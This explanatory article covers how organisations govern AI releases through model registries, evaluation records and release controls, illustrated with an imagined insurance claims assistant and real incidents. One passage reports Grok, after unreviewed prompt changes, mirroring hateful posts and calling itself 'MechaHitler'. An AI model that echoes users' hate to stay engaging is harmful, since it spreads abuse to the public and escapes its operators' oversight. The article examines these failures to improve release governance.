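# Tools for governing AI inside organisations: evaluation records, model registries and release controls

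## What an organisation needs to know before it releases an AI system

An AI release process is the set of checks, records and approvals an organisation uses to release an AI system, or a change to one, to its users. To decide whether to release, the organisation needs to know which exact version users will get, which tests the team ran on that version, what they found, and who accepted the remaining risk. It also needs to know how anyone will notice a problem after release and how they will undo it.

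For a small program, one engineer can remember the answers. That stops working once a system has many parts, different people change them at different times, and some of them belong to another company. Organisations therefore use four kinds of software tool. A model registry gives each model or system version an identity, a history, an owner and a release status. An evaluation tracker stores test results and the conditions under which the tests were run. A release gate blocks a version's release until it meets stated requirements. A monitor measures how the released system behaves in use and alerts staff when that behaviour changes.

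### A claims assistant

An imaginary insurer wants an assistant to help customers claim for damage to their homes. It rents a model rather than training one. The model is hosted, meaning that it runs on the provider's computers and the insurer's software reaches it over the internet. The software starts every conversation with a system prompt, a page of standing instructions about tone, what the assistant may promise and when to call in a human claims handler. A retrieval index holds a searchable copy of the insurer's policy documents. For each question, the software looks up the most relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. The assistant also has two tools, which are programs the model can call. One looks up a customer's policy and claim record, and the other pays claims of up to 500 euros.

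The hosted model in this arrangement is the trained weights, the numbers set during training. The AI system is everything a customer meets, which includes the model and its prompts, tools, retrieval data, filters and settings. People often confuse the two. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found many definitions of an AI system but few of a model, and those few were often derivative. They propose that a component belongs to the model if it consists of trained parameters, along with the architecture needed to run them. This test excludes the system prompt, the documents in the retrieval index and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. It includes a small set of extra weights that someone trains and attaches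 to a model. It also includes filters that are trained classifiers, but not those that are plain rules.

By this test, everything the insurer built lies outside the model. European law makes much the same distinction. *Recital 97* of the AI Act describes models as essential components of AI systems that need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. The European Commission says an AI agent will typically count as an AI system for that reason, which would cover an assistant that can look up records and make payments.

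The distinction between a model and the system built around it affects who is responsible for a fault. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court held the system's makers responsible because the parts they had added around the model drew out the behaviour. The distinction also affects what a test result covers. Companies often sell a bundle of weights, safety filters and built-in prompts as a "model", and Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, a document describing the model and its limits, includes product-level filtering. An insurer that reads a provider's safety scores needs to know whether those filters were on during the tests and whether they will apply when its own customers use the system.

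### How a change to one part changes the whole

Suppose the claims assistant works well in March, and four things change over the next few weeks. The provider updates the hosted model, which now writes dates in a format that the payment tool rejects. A manager adds a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers, and the assistant stops mentioning exclusions. An engineer replaces the embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that software can search it by meaning, but forgets to rebuild the index, and customers' questions start to match the wrong passages. The team behind the claims database corrects the lookup tool so that it returns the loss with the excess, the share the customer pays, already subtracted. The prompt still tells the assistant to subtract the excess, so the assistant subtracts it a second time.

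Only the first of these changes produces an error message. The last one was even an improvement, taken alone.

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, describe such links as undeclared behavioural couplings. A prompt suits the model its author tuned it for, and an index works only with the embedding model that produced it, but no file records either fact. Ordinary software has package managers, programs that read a list of required versions and reject incompatible combinations, but no comparable tool checks whether a prompt suits a model. A hosted model is the hardest part to manage, because an insurer can restore last month's prompt but not last month's model once the provider stops serving it. Silent changes to a model can be large. On one benchmark that Cesarano and Monperrus cite, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to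 51% in three months.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints about the company's coding assistant in the spring of 2026 to three changes outside the model's weights. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium. On 26 March, it shipped a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, and the assistant lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April, the company added a line to the system prompt that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and most final answers at 100.

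The bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression from the prompt line. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Each change reached a different group of users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a general decline. Anthropic did not resolve all three until 20 April.

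The effort setting is different from the other cases because tests had already shown slightly weaker results at medium effort. The company judged the loss worth the extra speed, but users disagreed. More testing would not have settled this, because the open question was who gets to accept a known loss and on whose behalf.

### What an evaluation is

An evaluation tests an AI system by giving it an input and applying grading logic to its output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at a task, and a grader as the logic that scores some aspect of the attempt. It defines an evaluation suite as a collection of tasks with a common aim.

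In one task for the claims assistant, a customer might report a burst pipe and a loss of 300 euros, under a policy that covers burst pipes with an excess of 100 euros. The trial succeeds if the assistant looked up the policy and the payment system then shows a transfer of 200 euros. Telling the customer that the money is on its way is not enough. Anthropic separates the transcript, the full record of what happened in a trial, from the outcome, the state of the world at the end of it. A short program can grade the outcome by reading the payment record. Whether the assistant explained the excess clearly is harder to score, so teams use human reviewers or a second model with written criteria. Model graders are flexible, but their verdicts vary, and teams need to compare them regularly with human judgement. The suite should also contain tasks where the assistant should refuse, such as a claim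 for flood damage under a policy that excludes floods, because otherwise a team can raise its score by making the assistant pay every claim.

An organisation's pre-release evaluation tests the model together with the software around it. A provider's published scores come from tests with different prompts and tools, so they help an insurer choose a model but are weak evidence that the insurer's assistant will pay the right amount.

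The same input can produce different outputs on different runs. If each trial succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* trials succeed is *p*^*k*, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.75 and *k* = 3, these are about 42% and 98%. A programmer who can throw away bad drafts may care about the chance of at least one success. An insurer has to care about the chance that every trial succeeds, because a customer with a burst pipe gets only one conversation. Even at *p* = 0.99, the chance of handling 100 claims without a failure is only about 37%.

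### How ordinary software reaches its users

Software teams automated their releases long before they released AI systems. A continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipeline is software that automatically builds, tests and delivers each change. In *Continuous Integration*, Fowler (2006) defined the first of these as a practice in which team members combine their work frequently, usually at least daily, and an automated build with tests checks each combination for errors. Continuous delivery also automates the remaining steps that make a tested change ready for users.

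In Trunk Based Development's *Continuous Integration (CI)*, the classic steps start with compiling the code and its tests, followed by unit tests on small pieces, tests of whole services, and functional tests of the product as a user would meet it. If a step fails, the change goes back to its author. According to a timeline kept by the Agile Alliance, an association of software practitioners, Microsoft built Windows NT daily in the 1990s, which people then considered extreme. Continuous integration became a core practice of Extreme Programming, a method for running software projects, in 1998, and CruiseControl, an early dedicated tool, followed in 2001.

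All this relies on the program doing the same thing each time and on somebody being able to write down the right result in advance. Both conditions are harder to meet with AI systems. The claims assistant may pass a test today and fail it tonight with nothing changed, so a single pass is weak evidence, and the pipeline has to use success rates over repeated trials.

No one can write a complete specification either. An insurer can state that the assistant must never pay more than 500 euros, and ordinary code can enforce that limit, but the insurer cannot list every way a customament might describe a leak, or the right reply to each. Organisations use learned models to handle situations they cannot list, so any test suite is only a sample of those situations, chosen by people who did not foresee the rest. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde,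 2026), a review of 44 studies, points out that established safety standards such as the railway standard EN 50126-1 largely assume deterministic behaviour, static code review and test coverage that engineers fix in advance.

The behaviour of an AI system also depends on the data that shaped the model and the data it receives in use. After a severe storm, the claims assistant may face questions unlike any in its suite. Its answers can get worse while processor load and memory readings stay normal, as Nirujan and colleagues note of such declines generally. Cesarano and Monperrus write that ordinary software tends to fail with an error that points to the broken part, while AI systems that fail go on returning plausible results. They imagine a team that re-indexes its documents, tightens a filter and edits its system prompt within the same two weeks, after which answers deteriorate. Unless the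 team recorded which version of each part produced each response, it cannot tell which change made the answers worse. The Claude Code episode followed nearly the same pattern.

### Early history: machine-learning operations

Engineers at Google described most of these difficulties a decade earlier, in systems that predicted clicks on advertisements or sorted spam. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues argued that machine-learning systems build up technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts create later, in places that ordinary code review does not cover. They coined the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything" because a model mixes all its inputs together, so altering one input or setting can alter the weight of every other input. They estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest moving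 data in and out. They also warned that lines of configuration can far outnumber lines of traditional code, though teams often treated testing them as an afterthought. The paper reports experience and does not measure how often such failures occurred. But the double-subtracted excess exactly fits its account of silent upstream corrections, in which a model that has adapted to a faulty input can get worse when somebody repairs that input.

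In 2017, *The ML Test Score*, by Breck, Cai and colleagues, set out a checklist of 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. Several are early forms of today's release controls. An automated system must approve or veto a new model before it reaches users. A new model should first serve a small fraction of traffic, a practice now known as a canary release. Staff should be able to return quickly to an earlier version, and should practise this outside emergencies.

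On Breck and colleagues' scale of 28 tests, a team earned half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score was the lowest of the four section totals, so a team with no monitoring scored zero even if it had perfect marks elsewhere. The scale describes a score of zero as "more of a research project than a productionized system". Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that no test was in use at more than 80% of them. One team discovered in the interview that a thousand-line file producing its model's inputs had no tests. Another realised that it would not notice if its worldwide service began to fail in a single country. The check for differences between the data a model sees in training and in use was among the least common, although such differences had caused trouble for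 many teams. These findings come from one company with an unusually strong testing culture, and the interviews did not establish whether high-scoring teams had fewer failures. A score also lets teams test just to earn points, and such testing may reveal little about risk.

The field that grew out of this work is called machine-learning operations, or MLOps. It extends DevOps, the practice of combining software development with operations, to systems that contain learned models. Its early tools were built for companies that trained their own models, often every day. Much of the 2017 checklist therefore does not apply to the insurer, which has no training run to reproduce and no training data to inspect. The insurer can still validate a new version, try it on a few customers first, watch the results and go back to the old prompt. It can go back to the old model only while the provider keeps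 it available.

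## Model registries: what is registered and how versions are told apart

Most model registries, the databases that identify each version and record its status, were developed for teams that train models and need to store the weight files. The insurer with the claims assistant has no weights to store, so its registry entry has to describe the whole assistant.

MLflow, an open-source toolkit for machine-learning teams, illustrates the basic scheme. Each registered model has a unique name. The first model a team saves under that name becomes version 1, and each later one takes the next number. The team can also attach an alias, a movable label such as "champion", to any one version. A program that loads the model by number always gets the same version, while one that uses an alias gets whichever version the alias points to at the time.

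### A full entry for the claims assistant

If the insurer registered its assistant in early March, before any of the changes that later went wrong, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | claims-assistant, version 14 |
| Created | 2 March 2026, by the build pipeline |
| Content hash | 9f2c…e41b, calculated from the list of parts below |
| Hosted model | Provider's exact model ID; no hash available; last tested 2 March; retirement date 30 November |
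| Settings | Temperature 0.2, medium reasoning effort |
| System prompt | Revision 31, with its own hash |
| Retrieval index | Built 1 March from 212 policy documents, with its own hash; embedding model version 2 |
| Tools | Claim lookup 4.2 (returns the loss before the excess); payments 2.0 (limit 500 euros) |
| Filters | Personal-data filter, revision 6 |
| Lineage | Follows version 13; code commit 7ac1; reason for change: new flood exclusions |
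| Owner | Head of home claims; technical contact in the assistant team |
| Intended use | Damage claims by private customers |
| Risk tier | High, because it pays money without a human decision |
| Evaluation records | Links to the test runs on version 14 |
| Release status | Approved 5 March, in use since 6 March |
| Aliases | production |

The rows from the hosted model down to the filters are immutable. If someone corrects a comma in the prompt, the result is version 15, and version 14 stays as it was. Without this rule, the tests and the approval would refer to something that no longer exists.

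A version number is reliable only if people follow the numbering rule, so the registry also stores a content hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single letter produces a different one. The registry can hash each part, list the hashes and then hash the list, so that one string identifies the whole combination. If the running system produces a different string, staff compare the hashes of the parts to find which part changed. A hash does not show who made a file. That requires a cryptographic signature. The insurer also cannot hash the hosted model, because it never receives the weights. It can record only the provider's name for the model and the date it last tested the model served under that name.

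The owner, release status and aliases have to stay editable because people change jobs and versions go in and out of use, so the registry should leave them out of the hash and keep a dated history of changes. To return customers to version 13, staff can point the alias "production" back at it without touching the application's code. But if a tester files a result under "production" instead of "version 14", the result will appear to describe a different system once the alias moves. A program that looks up the alias only when it starts will also keep running the old version until somebody restarts it.

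Lineage lets staff trace a bad answer back to its source. If the insurer had trained the model, they could trace the answer to the training data, code and settings. Here they can trace it to the documents in the index and to the commit (a saved state of the code) from which the pipeline built the assistant.

This entry would have exposed only some of the insurer's later problems. The manager's prompt edit would have created a new version with a stated reason. The mismatched embedding model would have appeared as an inconsistency in the index row. Another team corrected the lookup tool, so the registry would have caught that change only if that team also had to register its tools, or if a check compared the tool's output with the words "before the excess". The entry would not have shown the provider's update.

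### Trackers, catalogues, hubs and agent registries

An experiment tracker records every attempt, including those a team discards, while a registry holds the few versions that somebody might release. MLflow contains both and links each registered version to the run or notebook that produced it. A data catalogue lists an organisation's datasets, what they contain and who may read them. Public model hubs such as Hugging Face let people publish weights for others to download. A publisher can replace the files under an existing name, so a company that downloads a model should register its own copy and record the exact revision.

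An agent registry lists the agents an organisation runs, which are AI systems that take actions through tools. It records each agent's permissions and the person on whose authority it acts, so the insurer could check which of its agents can make payments. Some products do part of this. MLflow's *Manage Versions and Aliases* describes a registry for tool servers, the programs that offer tools to a model, with numbered versions, aliases and a status such as "active" or "deprecated". The insurer could register its lookup and payment tools there, but the entries would not show which assistants may call them.

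An inventory of AI uses lists the business decisions in which an organisation relies on AI, and how much depends on each. The claims assistant would have one line in the inventory and perhaps forty versions in the registry. The inventory can also include uses that have no registry entry, such as a claims handler pasting customers' letters into a public chatbot.

### What bank inventories cover

Banks have kept inventories of this kind for years as part of model risk management, which aims to prevent losses from decisions based on faulty or misused models. In the United States, the main guidance was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of national banks, issued in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised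 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new text describes a comprehensive inventory of models in use or under development as "common industry practice". The agencies say an effective inventory holds enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all the models together. Combined risk arises when models depend on one another or share data, assumptions or methods. The agencies grade a model's materiality by its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much of the business its output affects. It may be enough to identify an immaterial model and watch for changes that would make it material.

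The insurer can set the assistant's risk tier in much the same way. If the assistant handles 2,000 claims a month and can pay up to 500 euros on each, the exposure is at most a million euros a month. The assistant's purpose is to decide whether customers get paid, which is another reason for a high tier.

SR 26-2 defines a model as any complex method that draws on statistics, economics or finance theory to produce numerical estimates from data. This definition covers more than a file of weights, but a footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers an old statistical model that scores loan applications but not an assistant that reads letters and moves money. Under the same footnote, banks should let their existing risk management determine the controls for whatever the guidance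 leaves out, so the exclusion gives a bank no good reason to drop its assistants from the inventory.

OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that it sets no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. They also announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, but had not issued it when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* on 9 July 2026.

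The concern about combined risk applies strongly to the systems that the guidance excludes. Twenty assistants in one bank may all use the same hosted model, so a change by the provider reaches all twenty on the same day. The bank can find the affected assistants quickly only if its inventory records which model each one uses.

### How registry products move a version towards release

MLflow used to offer fixed stages such as Staging, Production and Archived, and a version could be in only one of them at a time. MLflow 3 replaced these with more flexible aliases, according to the documentation of ZenML, a tool for building machine-learning pipelines that works with MLflow. One version can now carry several aliases, and a team can create one for a canary release or for a single country. Teams mark progress with tags, for instance by changing `validation_status` from "pending" to "approved".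 MLflow lists role-based access controls, which limit who may change what, as a feature of managed services such as Databricks. In a plain installation, an "approved" tag may therefore show only that someone set it.

Amazon SageMaker, a machine-learning service, registers each version of a model as a model package and collects the versions in a model package group. Each package also records its approval status. Barking Iguana's *Governed Model Promotion on SageMaker*, a practitioner's blog post, explains that each package has a whole-number version that cannot be changed and that packages arriving from a pipeline start as "PendingManualApproval". A reviewer, or a program acting for one, then sets the status to "Approved" or "Rejected".

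Changing a version's approval status in Amazon SageMaker can change which model customers get. According to AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*, changing a version from "Rejected" to "Approved" starts a deployment, and changing it from "Approved" to "Rejected" deploys the latest version that is still approved. Suppose a team approved version 13, found a fault in it and moved on to version 14 without marking 13 as rejected. If the team then rejects 14, SageMaker deploys the faulty version 13 again.

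SageMaker also lets each company define its own lifecycle stages. The sample stages in AWS's *Set up Staging Construct Examples* run from "Proposal" through "Development", "QA" (quality assurance), "PreProduction" and "Production" to "Archived", each with its own status. A sample access policy lets a data scientist approve a model in development and submit it to quality assurance as "PendingApproval", but not approve it in quality assurance. SageMaker keeps a history of these changes and can notify other software when one occurs.

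Databricks, a data-platform company, combines MLflow with Unity Catalog, its catalogue of data and other assets. Each model has a three-level name consisting of catalogue, schema (a folder within the catalogue) and model, so the insurer's might be `prod.insurance.claims_assistant`. The entry for a version holds the location of its files and the identifier of the run that produced them. Every version must also have a signature, which here is a declaration of the inputs the model accepts and the outputs it returns, not a cryptographic signature. This could catch a date in the wrong format but not an excess subtracted twice, because the wrong amount is still a valid number. Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* warns that a version in the `prod` catalogue does not necessarily serve production traffic. An auditor who wants to know what customers are getting must also check the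 running service.

Weights & Biases, a commercial service best known for experiment tracking, uses a broader unit called an artifact, a versioned bundle of files that can hold a model or a dataset. Teams link selected artifact versions to a shared registry and promote them with aliases. Administrators can protect some aliases so that only certain people can move them.

A company that rents its model can use any of these products by registering a file that lists the assistant's parts. MLflow 3 also lets a team create an entry for an external model. The team chooses what goes into the list, and a product will accept a list that leaves out the system prompt.

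### What counts as a new version

For safety purposes, any change that could alter the system's behaviour should produce a new system version. A quantised copy of a model stores each weight with fewer bits, to save memory and money, and a fine-tuned copy has had further training. Both have different weights from the original, so each needs its own version, a recorded link to the original, and its own tests. If an engineer saves identical weights in another file format, the file's hash changes although the model's calculations may not. The organisation then runs some unnecessary tests, but that is better than missing a real change.

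A router is a program that sends each request to one of several models, often an easy question to a cheap model and a hard one to an expensive model. The system version has to include the router, its rules or weights, and every model it can choose, because together they determine the answers customers get. If the insurer raised the threshold for using the expensive model, more customers would get answers from the cheap one, even though both models and the prompt stayed the same. The logs also need to record which model answered each request, because the system version alone doesn't identify it.

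Versions of hosted models are harder to tell apart because the provider decides which model a name points to. Google replaces the model behind its "latest" alias with every new release of that type, gives two weeks' notice by email, and advises most production applications to use a specific stable model. On 19 May 2026, `gemini-flash-latest` began to return Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), which reproduces Google's release notes. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a release of `chat-latest` on 5 May and new snapshots behind the same name on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August. OpenAI also recommends a named model for production use. An insurer that had registered `chat-latest` in early May would have had four different models under the same registry entry by August.

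The format of a model ID does not show whether it will always refer to the same version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a fixed snapshot. Anthropic does not update the weights or configuration behind a fixed ID, but it sometimes changes the software that serves the model, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic that picks each word. It warns that customers may see minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI made a comparable change on 13 March 2026, when it fixed a bug in the component that processes images for GPT-5.4. It told customers that some uses might improve and that they did not need to do anything. A company using GPT-5.4 to assess photographs of damage would still have had reason to repeat its tests.

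Even a dated model name can later point to a different model. In *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, xAI announced that requests for several retired models, including `grok-4-0709`, would go to the newer `grok-4.3` at low reasoning effort. The old names would still work, so customers would not have to change their code. This prevents an outage, but it also means that a customer's staff get no error message when the model they tested is gone.

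The insurer can protect itself by registering the most specific model ID the provider offers, recording its retirement date, saving the model name returned with each response, and rerunning a fixed set of tests on a schedule. When the provider announces a replacement model, the insurer should register a new version of the assistant, even though none of the assistant's own files have changed.

A registered version of an AI system cannot include everything that shapes its answers. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 model searched the web for its own surname when users asked for it. It found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", according to an xAI statement quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2025). For a system with live search, the registry can record the search tool and its restrictions but not the pages it will find, so answers can change even when the model does not.

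A registry that stores only weights would show no change when the same weights are given a new prompt. Yet in a series of incidents, a few lines of instructions drastically changed what a chatbot published.

### The Grok prompt changes of 2025

Grok answers users' posts on the social network X. According to PolitiFact, users found in February 2025 that Grok's instructions kept it from naming Elon Musk when they asked who spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then a senior engineer at xAI, wrote that an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

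On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on X. xAI traced this to an unauthorised prompt change made early that day, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company reversed the change. It already had a review process for prompts, but said the process "was circumvented in this incident", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

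xAI announced three remedies, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* described. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review. And a team would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

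Less than two months later, Grok was posting antisemitic comments and calling itself "MechaHitler", shortly after xAI had made two changes. On 6 July, xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated code that ran before the request reached the model. This update added old instructions that xAI had meant to abandon. The company noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and switched Grok off on X that afternoon, after the update had been live for 16 hours.

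xAI blamed the second change. Its staff ran ablations, tests that remove one piece at a time to see which piece causes an effect, and identified three lines in the old instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, this led Grok to join in. The company deleted the old code, restructured the system, repeated its tests on the posts that had set off the replies, and promised to publish the new prompt, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* and xAI's own statement report. It also said it had added monitoring and further checks before release. That same evening it had removed the line of 6 July as well, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.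 The only account of the old code comes from xAI.

An experiment by the *New York Times* is more direct evidence that prompts need their own versions. Its reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's API, using system prompts that the company had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* reports that, when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the prompt of 16 May but took a side under the prompt of 6 July. The reporters could recreate the older behaviour because xAI's earlier prompts were available. A company loses that ability if it overwrites its prompt file, and may lose it if a provider holds the only copy. OpenAI, for example, announced in June 2026 that it would withdraw the reusable prompts that customers had stored on its platform.

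xAI had a review process in May, but an employee got around it, which complicates the case for review. To prevent that, the live service has to refuse any prompt that lacks a registered and approved version, whoever submits it. Even this rule might have failed in July if it had covered only the main prompt file. Willison observed that the line about political correctness was missing from xAI's published prompt history. Code had added it later, outside the text that the public could inspect. The registry therefore needs to hash all the standing instructions as the model receives them, after every program has added its part, excluding only text that changes between conversations.

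## Evaluation records: what must be stored for a test result to mean anything

The registry entry for version 14 of the claims assistant links to its test runs. If an engineer reports only that version 14 scored 93%, nobody can tell which claims the assistant handled, whether it could make payments, or who decided which answers were right. An evaluation record stores these details with the result so others can interpret the score and repeat the test.

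### A record for the claims assistant

The insurer's suite might contain 120 invented claims, each with a correct payment, which is zero when the policy excludes the loss. The record of the run on 2 March could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| System version | claims-assistant, version 14, hash 9f2c…e41b | Ties the result to one exact set of parts |
| Model name returned | Provider's exact model ID, the same in all 600 responses | Reveals a switch of model during the run |
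| Suite and dataset | Home-claims suite, version 6, with its own hash; test customer database of 20 February | Identifies the questions, the correct answers and the data behind them |
| Prompt template | Revision 4; each task arrives as the customer's first message, with no worked examples | Fixes how the test software presents a task |
| Tools and effort allowed | Claim lookup 4.2; payments 2.0 on a test account; no web access; at most 20 tool calls and five minutes per trial | Separates inability from lack of time or tools |
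| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2; medium reasoning effort; no random seed available | Helps explain variation between trials |
| Scorers | Payment check, code commit 51be; clarity judge with exact model ID and revision 3 of its instructions | Fixes the standard for a correct answer |
| Items and repeats | 120 tasks, five trials each; three trials restarted after network errors | Gives the amount of evidence |
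| Result | Correct payment in 560 of 600 trials (93.3%), and in all five trials on 102 tasks; 88% of answers clear | The score itself |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for correct payments: 89.9% to 96.8% | Shows how far chance could have moved the score |
| Transcripts | All 600, with tool calls; deletion date March 2031 | Lets others check or repeat the grading |
| Date and person responsible | 2 March 2026; lead tester, assistant team | Someone can answer questions |

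Several fields overlap with the registry entry because test software can override a system's normal settings. A tester might switch off the payments tool for safety, or lower the temperature to get steadier results, and the score would then apply to a version of the assistant that customers never use. The restarts matter because a tester who reruns only the failures will raise the score. The interval uses the 120 tasks as the sample because five trials on one claim are weak evidence about any other claim.

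A leaderboard, a public ranking of models, typically reduces a run like this to one number, from which nobody can reconstruct the record. A unit test also gives a short result, usually pass or fail, which is enough for code that behaves the same way every time. A monitoring metric, such as the share of conversations that the assistant hands to a claims handler, comes from real use. The insurer cannot repeat that measurement because customers choose the questions, and the insurer often does not know the right answers.

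### How current tools store runs

Inspect is an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It runs evaluations and writes a log of each run. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the log holds the task's name and version, the model and its settings, the limits on time, tokens and cost, the scorers, and the versions of the installed software packages. It also holds the commit of the test code and a "dirty" flag, which marks uncommitted changes to that code. For each trial, it stores the input, the correct answer, the conversation, the tool calls and the scores.

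UK AISI's *Log Files* explains how staff can correct a score while the log keeps the old value and records who changed it and why. One command turns a log back into a settings file that Inspect can use to repeat the run.

Inspect's log identifies a dataset by its name, its location and the IDs of its items, but doesn't include a hash of their content. If someone edits a question and keeps its ID, staff would have to compare the inputs in two logs to find the change. By default, Inspect saves the raw requests to the model provider only for the first few calls and for errors. It has no standard field for a registry version or for the person responsible for a run, so the insurer would have to add both as metadata.

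EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains lm-evaluation-harness, which runs standard benchmarks on language models. EleutherAI's *Entry Points* shows that the harness's results include the model's settings, the random seeds, the date, the commit of the test software and details of the computer. The harness also saves individual outputs unless the user turns this off. If a user gives it a model already in memory, the record may name only the type of program object, which does not identify the weights. Hugging Face's *Lighteval documentation* describes a log with a field for the model's commit hash, for models on the Hugging Face hub.

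The version of the test software can matter as much as the version of the model. According to EleutherAI's *Releases*, a 2024 change to how lm-evaluation-harness extracted answers raised a score on the English part of one maths test from 0% to 50%.

Evaluation tools such as Inspect, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM, a benchmark collection from Stanford University, save results in incompatible formats. *Every Eval Ever*, by Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), proposes a common format, with converters for all three. Each record includes who ran the test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the generation settings, and what each score means, including whether a higher number is better. A second file can hold the individual prompts and outputs. Nobody can alter a record once the project has accepted it, so contributors file corrections separately. The project can also keep different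 scores for the same model on the same test. Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, because the test software differed.

The schema accepts incomplete records, because a stricter one would have excluded many existing results, but it cannot restore details that were never recorded. Its database covers 22,235 models and 31 source formats. On average across those formats, only 23% of records include the temperature and 27% include the platform that served the model.

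Batzner and colleagues also reran fourteen HELM benchmarks on three models and compared each answer's score with the official records. On one benchmark, the two runs followed the same recipe but had no items in common, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official run of the Pythia model consisted of empty answers, which scored zero. The common format made both problems visible, but it did not always show the cause of a mismatch. A hash of the dataset would have revealed the first problem before anyone compared scores.

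The schema still has gaps when it is used to record tests of a company's assistant. In EvalEval's *Review summary*, a collection of comments on the schema, a reviewer asks about systems that route requests between several models and is told that support for them has been postponed. Drupal, an open-source project for building websites, proposes to adopt the schema and use its free-form fields to record the versions of the judge and scoring criteria. OpenEval organises its database around single test items, which suits researchers who are more interested in the test questions than in the systems being tested.

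### How far the setup moves a score

An AI system that uses tools has a scaffold, also called an agent harness. This is the software around the model that supplies the prompt, runs the tools and shortens the conversation when it gets too long. Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold matters.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the scaffold often affects the score more than the choice among leading models does. They cite public results on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of them in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, while six leading models in the standard scaffold scored within 4.9 points of each other. On *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, Opus 4.5 scored 38.4%, 48.1% and 61.7% in three scaffolds.

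A single run in each scaffold cannot separate the scaffold's effect from chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a small experiment in which GPT-4o attempted the same 15 customer-service tasks in four scaffolds. Its score varied by up to 0.267 (four tasks), but the noise in a single run was about 0.133 (two tasks).

To measure this noise, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds on programming tasks and repeated runs with nothing changed. Switching the scaffold changed a median of 13% of outcomes on the 45 hardest tasks, the same as rerunning with nothing changed. Switching the model changed 26%. Most of these changes cancelled out in the total score. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds.

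Scores did differ for some combinations of model and scaffold. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, the scaffold OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two, apparently because it did not continue answers that had hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of those two scaffolds. Turning off a third model's reasoning lowered its score by 11 points in one scaffold and slightly raised it in the others. The scaffold also affected cost, by a factor of 3 to 4 for one model.

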